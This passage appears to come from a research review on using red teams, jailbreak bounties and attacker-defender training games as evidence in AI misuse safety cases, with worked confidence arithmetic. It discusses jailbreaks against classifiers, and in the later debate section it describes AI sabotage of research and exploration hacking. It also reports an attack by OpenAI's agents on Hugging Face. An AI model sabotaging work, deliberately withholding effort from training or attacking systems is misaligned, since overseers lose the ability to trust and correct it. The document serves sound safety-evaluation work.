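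Familiar testers become less informative over time because the classifiers are trained on jailbreaks that earlier testers found. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had to restrict its offline test, built from red-teamers' attempts, to people whose attempts had never gone into training. A standing programme can't easily do that, because the same people return to a system trained on their earlier attempts. Their falling success rate may mean that the classifiers have become stronger in general or have learned to recognise these testers' habits. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions to keep the set fresh, but it also gave testers the old ones, with their grading checklists, for practice.

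Red-team results can also overstate the danger, because a jailbreak may make the model worse at its job. The same researchers found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one type of attack and to 32% under another. A novice with either jailbreak would therefore have a much less reliable assistant than the "unprotected model" in the uplift model. The developer can't rely on this drop, because it varied so much between the two attacks and someone may find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

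### The three kinds of evidence compared

The table sets these two kinds of test beside attackers that a developer trains in a game.

| | Attacker trained in a game | Expert red team | Bounty or public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Models that learn from a judge's scores | A few specialists, often with automated tools | Hundreds or thousands of volunteers, sometimes screened |
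| Unit | Success rate per attempt, or exploitability | Expert hours per jailbreak | Finds per hour or per query |
| Direction of the bound | A success puts a floor under the defender's weakness; a failure sets no limit on better attackers | The best attacker needs no more time than the experts did | A success works as it does for experts; no finds gives a ceiling on the rate for similar people working in similar ways |
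| What it misses | Attacks that training didn't reward, and faults outside the model | Novices' speed, and anything the team had no time to try | Finds that people keep or sell, and often narrow jailbreaks |
| How fast it goes stale | With every change to the defender, but a rerun needs only computing power | With every new model or new method, and a rerun needs the same scarce people | With every change to the safeguards, unless the programme keeps running |
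| Whether an outsider can repeat it | Yes, if the developer publishes the models and the judge | Partly, with different people and perhaps less access | Hardly, because the developer holds the logs and the crowd has changed |

Trained attackers do better than people on scale and consistency. A developer can run the same attacker against every version of a model under identical conditions, whereas human testers learn, lose interest and leave. It can also run the attacker all day and train the defender on each success. Outsiders can sometimes repeat the tests, as rival groups did with Self-RedTeam, but they can't do so with OpenAI's GPT-Red unless the company shares it. Trained attackers also have an advantage in testing for weapons risks. Anthropic had to give its volunteers questions that were safe to hand out, while an automated attacker can work on the questions a real misuser would ask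 without any outsider seeing them. The developer must then secure the attacker and its records as carefully as it would the answers.

People do better than trained attackers at finding kinds of failure that the developer hadn't thought of. The trained attackers in the previous section tended to settle on a narrow range of methods. Testing of Anthropic's earlier classifiers revealed two classes of attack that exploited a basic limitation of the design, in which one classifier read prompts and another read answers without seeing the prompts. The company then changed the design so that one classifier reads both. Self-play could have made the old classifiers better at their separate jobs, but it wouldn't have changed the division between them. The error that let through 128 extra tokens is an even clearer example because it was in the software around the models. The same researchers report that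 infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and no equilibrium of the training game covers those.

Human testers' motives are also closer to a misuser's, but only in part. A bounty participant wants an answer that passes the grader, and the highest-scoring reports in the first bounty show that such an answer can be far from one that works. Having a red team carry out a harmless task using the model's instructions would test usefulness better, but it would be slower and more expensive.

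Some of the strongest results come from people who use automated tools. The experts who broke the two-stage version had them, and The Star describes AISI's red team using its own software to send thousands of prompts. Such a team can change its approach when the software stops making progress, which a trained attacker often can't do. A developer that already has an attacker from a training game could give it to outside experts and record how many hours they need to break the released system with it.

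## How much weight a reviewer could give an equilibrium claim

A developer that has trained a defender, hired experts and run a bounty still has to combine the results into one argument for reviewers who can approve or stop the release. How much an equilibrium claim adds to that argument depends on what the reviewers can check and how many other claims must also be true.

### Who reviews the argument, and what they can inspect

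At OpenAI, the first reviewers are employees. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared on 28 September 2026, adds guidelines for training runs. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

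*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. A team member who didn't write the safety case writes a dissent report, pointing out holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument. The guidelines concern models that misbehave during training, so they don't cover a claim about jailbreaks of a released model. But a dissent report would also be an obvious place to list the defeaters of a misuse case.

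On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models for safety risks, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the assessors may see, including saved copies of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. Someone testing an equilibrium claim would need much the same things: the frozen defender, the judge and its scoring rules, and enough computing power to train a new attacker. However, the assessments concern whether models work against their developers and whether monitors would notice, and none covers outsiders trying to misuse a released model.

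The assessors' access also has limits. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, Transluce can read safety case documentation, but its first assessment lasts six weeks. Apollo has six people and four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics object that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

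Time may matter more than access when a reviewer checks an equilibrium claim. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face had only six days on site. Six days would be enough to repeat a training run the size of AdvGame's, which took at most two days. But OpenAI spent six months training successive versions of GPT-Red, and no visiting reviewer could repeat that.

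Anthropic has given METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, except for model architectures, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The exclusion would matter little here, since someone can train an attacker using only the defender's responses. Even limited access can produce findings. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and the non-profit Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October.

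Public rules are still limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's risk assessments to California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. The United States has no equivalent national law, and Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory requirements. OpenAI counts its outside assessments towards the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Government institutes such as UK AISI attack finished models and publish results about those attacks, not about how the developer trained the model. Brundage (2026), with co-authors from more than two dozen organisations, concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety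 claims are accurate. Most reviewers of an equilibrium claim will therefore have to judge it from the developer's documents.

### How confidence passes up an argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how sure a reviewer can be of a whole safety case, given how sure they are of its parts. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. The reviewer first checks that the logic is sound, then gives each bottom-level claim a probability based on its evidence and combines these probabilities step by step up to the top claim. Each step also needs a probability for its side-claim, which explains why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one.

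Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities. The product method multiplies them, which is correct if the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each probability from 1 to get a doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming it. The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the claims' individual chances of being false, so the method gives a valid lower limit on the probability that all the claims are true, however they are related.

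Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small part of the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, which covers the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. That claim depends on three others, about monitoring, updating the safety case and shutting the model down. Each of the three has a side-claim, and another side-claim joins them together, making seven components. Barrett and colleagues used illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence and included further doubts about the side-claims. The product method gave 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero.

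They then asked how sure a reviewer would have to be of each component to reach 95% overall. If every component has the same probability *p*, the two methods give:

- Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 99.27%
- Sum of doubts: 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* = 99.29%

Either way, each component needs about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve for any claim in the example, which is only a fragment of a much larger case.

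An equilibrium argument needs five assumptions about how well the training game matches the deployed service. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That chance would be 50% if no two assumptions could fail together, and 90% if all five always held or failed together, so it depends heavily on how they are related. To reach 95% with independent assumptions, the reviewer would have to be about 99% sure of each.

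These figures also hold only if the defender is as close to equilibrium as the developer claims. If the reviewer thinks there is an even chance of that, 59% becomes 30%.

The 59% is the probability that the argument holds, not that the model is safe. If the model violates one assumption, it may still be hard to misuse, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to think so.

In this arithmetic, each added uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer who writes out every assumption scores worse than one who leaves some out. Merging two of the five assumptions into one, and keeping it at 90%, would raise the result from 59% to 66% without new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments to correct for this, but these are subjective. They also advise using absolute figures with caution, and mainly for less critical systems. The probabilities for individual claims also have to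 come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as the expert panel, so that other people could at least repeat the estimates.

The probabilities are more useful for deciding what to work on, and a developer should start with the assumption the reviewer is least sure of. If the reviewer gives all five assumptions 90%, raising one to 99% only moves the probability that all five hold from 59% to 65%. If the reviewer gives one assumption 50%, that probability can't exceed 50%, however sure they are of the other four.

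### An equilibrium claim as the main support

Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong claim that a reviewer can hold with little confidence from a weaker one they can hold with more. "The defender answers every prompt safely" is a strong claim, and the uplift model doesn't always need it. In the model's worked example, risk stays below the threshold if a novice spends at least 32 minutes on evasion for each answered request. If each try takes about five minutes, the defender can meet this condition by answering harmfully on at most 15% of tries, provided that this limit holds for every prompt.

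If the game gives the defender −1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any safe one, its exploitability is the highest rate of harmful answers that any prompt can get. The developer can then write the following fragment.

| Claim | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G | A novice spends at least 32 minutes on evasion for each answered request | G1 and G2 |
| G1 | No prompt gets a harmful answer from the deployed assistant on more than 15% of tries | G1.1, G1.2 and G1.3 |
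| G1.1 | In the game, exploitability of at most 0.15 limits harmful answers to 15% of tries | Proof |
| G1.2 | The defender's exploitability is at most 0.15 | Training levelled off, and new attackers gained less than 0.15 |
| G1.3 | The game matches the deployed service | Tests of the five assumptions |
| G2 | A try takes at least five minutes | Red-team logs and rate limits |

The mathematics contributes little to this argument because, with these payoffs, G1.2 is almost the same claim as G1, restated for the training game. Barrett and colleagues include circularity in their checklist of defeaters, meaning that a claim relies on the conclusion it should support. G1.2 isn't strictly circular, since the developer offers separate evidence for it, but all the difficulty of proving G1 now lies in proving G1.2.

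The main defeaters of this fragment are as follows.

| Defeater | Affects | Can current evidence answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof doesn't fit the rewards that the developer used in training | G1.1 | Yes. The reviewer can check the algebra and the reward settings |
| A better attacker would find a prompt that works on more than 15% of tries | G1.2 | No. Trained attackers give only a lower bound on exploitability |
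| The judge passes some harmful answers as safe | G1.3 | Partly. Threat experts can grade a sample, but it may not include answers that fool the judge |
| Users can do things that the training attacker couldn't | G1.3 | Partly. The developer can test or switch off each way into the product |
| The released model differs from the trained one | G1.3 | Yes, until the next update |
| Attackers use software to make many tries a minute | G2 | Partly. Rate limits slow one account but not necessarily a group of accounts |

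In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, not just less probable, until somebody refutes the defeater or formally accepts it as a residual risk. Every claim above it is unsupported too. The doubt about a better attacker leaves G1.2, G1 and G unsupported, however confident the reviewer is about everything else. The developer could accept the doubt as a residual risk, but would then have to estimate the chance and severity of an undiscovered jailbreak, which is the estimate the safety case was supposed to provide.

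Existing results refute the claim for the published models. Self-RedTeam's defender failed on almost half of the WildJailbreak prompts. With random sampling switched off, each of those prompts would work 100% of the time, far above the 15% limit.

The defeater about automated tries would also lower the target. If an attacker's software makes one try a minute, 32 minutes of evasion means 32 tries, and the limit on harmful answers drops from 15% to about 3%.

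### The same evidence behind a red-team result

A developer can support the same top-level claim without claiming an equilibrium. The main evidence is then how long skilled people took to break the safeguards, and the developer uses the trained attacker to address a doubt about their work.

| Claim | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| R | A novice spends at least 32 minutes on evasion for each answered request | R1, R2 and R3 |
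| R1 | Red-team members spent at least 32 minutes on evasion for each answered request | Evasion cost curves |
| R2 | Novices are no faster than the red team | Comparison of skills, budgets and tools |
| R3 | The developer will find out and respond if attacks become quicker | Standing bounty and a plan for patches |
| Defeater of R2 | Novices could pick up a quicker attack that the red team missed | New attackers, trained against the frozen assistant, found no quicker one |

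This version depends on R2, which is narrower than G1.2 because it concerns what novices can do rather than every possible prompt, including ones that no human or machine has written. A developer can collect evidence for R2 by watching novices try. R2 can still be wrong, since novices can copy a jailbreak that somebody else found, but the trained attacker is directly relevant to that weakness.

The theorem doesn't appear in the table. The training game contributes an attacker and a record of what it failed to find. If a reviewer rejected the theorem, R would be no weaker. If they also rejected the trained attacker, R would be only as strong as an ordinary red-team result.

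The difference in structure also changes how confident a reviewer can be in the top claim. Suppose a reviewer gives the red-team argument an 80% chance of holding and the complete equilibrium argument a 30% chance, and treats the two as independent. If either argument is enough to establish the top claim, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%. If the case needs both, the chance is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Compared with the red-team argument alone, adding the equilibrium argument raises the figure by six points if either is enough and lowers it by 56 if both are needed. Developers who add an equilibrium claim to make a case look more rigorous should check that the rest of the case doesn't depend on it.

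### Four possible roles

The strongest role an equilibrium result could have in a safety case is as the main proof, but it can't yet fill that role. Current methods can't establish that a defender that handles free-form prompts has low exploitability. If a product accepted only a few thousand inputs, the developer could check each one, and those checks would be the evidence, without any theorem about training.

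A second, independent line of support is more realistic. Barrett and colleagues describe a "confidence-building block", in which two pieces of evidence for the same claim raise confidence because they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. Evidence from trained attackers and from human experts plausibly meets this condition, since the two tend to find different kinds of weakness.

The value of a second line of evidence depends on how likely it was to find a weakness that the first one missed. Suppose that, after the red team's work, a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a serious weakness remains. If a trained attacker would find such a weakness half the time but finds nothing, the chance drops to 25%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, because it mostly repeats what the red team tried, the chance drops only to 37.5%.

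This overlap is easy to create by accident. A developer might start its attacker from a list of known jailbreak techniques, as *MAGIC* did with its 20 ways of rewriting a request, and give the same list to its red team. Both are then likely to miss any method not on the list. If the two also share a judge that misses a certain style of harmful answer, attacks that produce it count as failures for both, and the two clean results amount to one piece of evidence. A developer can reduce the overlap by having threat experts grade the red team's answers and by training the attacker without the red team's records. It can also measure its attacker's strength by running it on older models that people have already broken and counting how many of the known weaknesses it rediscovers. Developers rarely publish that number, and the second line of evidence is hard to weigh without it.

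Third, an equilibrium claim can be a reason to trust the training process. A theorem showing that the game's incentives favor the intended behavior helps explain why the developer chose the method. It shows little about the result, particularly because *MAGIC*'s theorem would hold without any attacker. The experiments give better support. When Paulus and colleagues stopped AdvGame's attacker from learning, the defender's failures roughly doubled. A reviewer could also ask for a record across several releases of how much training a new attacker needs to find a weakness. If that amount stayed flat or fell, it would be a warning that the process had stopped working.

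Of the four roles for a training game, supplying test attacks is the easiest to defend because it needs the fewest assumptions. If an attack works on the released system and a threat expert confirms that the result is harmful, it reveals a real weakness, even if the players were nowhere near equilibrium and the training judge was poor. However, this evidence can mostly only count against a release. A developer can use the attacks to find and fix problems, but if the attacks fail, a reviewer still has to ask how good the attacker was.

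### A safety case for alignment that also rests on equilibrium

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, address a similar problem in a different area, the risk that a very capable AI system doing research inside an AI company could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The developer would train the system by debate, in which two systems argue over the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a human's judgment of the argument. They hope that honesty is the best strategy for both sides at equilibrium. They believe theirs is the first safety case sketch to use theory about a training method, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

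Their case has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment stops the error rate from drifting above a slightly different limit.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth claim, which has no equivalent in any of the theorems for attacker-defender training. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that training will leave some errors, so they restrict the system to a setting that can tolerate them. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. The other works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset after each task.

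The debate safety case treats training that falls short of equilibrium as a problem to solve before anyone can rely on the case. The main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The case therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One of several proposed ways to get this evidence is to freeze one debater, Alice, and train the other, Bob, further. If Alice's reward barely falls, she probably wasn't holding back. This test is essentially the same as training a new attacker against a frozen defender, and it has the same limit, since Bob may fail to find Alice's weaknesses.

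Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument from their sketch of a debate safety case. They say they don't know how to get exploration guarantees, and they suggest combining the debate argument with independent ones so that the case can survive flaws in each. A reviewer could apply the same caution to a developer's equilibrium claim about jailbreaks. Attackers in training can also fail to explore without doing so strategically. In Self-RedTeam, the Llama attacker refused to write roughly a quarter of its attacks.

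An error rate averaged over questions is useful when the researchers asking them aren't looking for errors. Misusers do look for errors, so a misuse safety case needs a limit on the error for each prompt, which is harder to establish.

The debate case's notion of a low-stakes setting carries over to misuse. A setting is low-stakes if ρ × *k* is small compared with the total at stake, where ρ limits the harm from one decision and *k* measures how long the system runs before retraining. In the worked example, a novice without safeguards would make 600 requests in 60 days. With daily patches, a newly found jailbreak would yield about ten answers, less than 2% of the total, before the developer could respond. That is arguably low-stakes if the developer notices the jailbreak. But if a harm needs only five answers, the attacker would finish on the first day, before retraining. An approximate equilibrium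 could therefore contribute to a case about long weapons projects well before it could contribute to one about quick harms.

### What assurance researchers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) that safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the name from industries such as aviation and nuclear power but left out most of the method. In those industries, engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their design, not because test planes didn't crash.

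Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case which only justifies a decision already made becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer wants to do. They want developers to start by identifying hazards, then assess and reduce the risk of each, and record what risk remains and who accepts it. They are also sceptical about mathematics. Formal methods, which prove properties of software, have long had problems even with modest programs. Feakins and colleagues expect them to struggle with the complexity of general-purpose neural networks.

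Equilibrium evidence can fairly be defended on timing, because attacker-defender training is a decision made during development and so is closer to what Feakins and colleagues ask for than a test on the finished model. This defense holds only if the developer keeps a record during training, including which harms the judge scores, why training stopped when it did, and which attacks kept working. A theorem and a final score wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's September guidelines also call for documentation before training continues.

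The York researchers' objection to formal methods only partly applies here. Liu and colleagues' theorem is about a game, so the size of the network doesn't make the proof harder. But the network matters once the developer claims that the theorem's conditions hold for a real model, and the researchers' doubt seems justified there.

A more basic gap in the training game is that the judge usually gives a harmful answer the same score whether it concerns petty fraud or a pathogen, so an equilibrium doesn't show which hazards the remaining failures involve. A developer could use its own hazard analysis to set larger losses for worse harms. The defender would then put more effort into the most serious requests, and the reviewer could trace that priority back to the analysis. Wu and colleagues' model of a limited defence budget suggests that the choice of payoffs could matter a great deal, because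 in that model a defender with ordinary payoffs defends against the common purposes and leaves the rare ones open.

Feakins and colleagues cite a principle for deciding when to stop reducing risk, and it may suit equilibrium evidence better than any proof does. British safety regulation asks for risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the risk owner keeps reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A training curve that has levelled off is some evidence that more of the same training would reduce the risk very little, but it doesn't show that the same is true of other measures. If a classifier or an identity check would cut the remaining risk cheaply, the developer would still have to add it, however well the game had converged.
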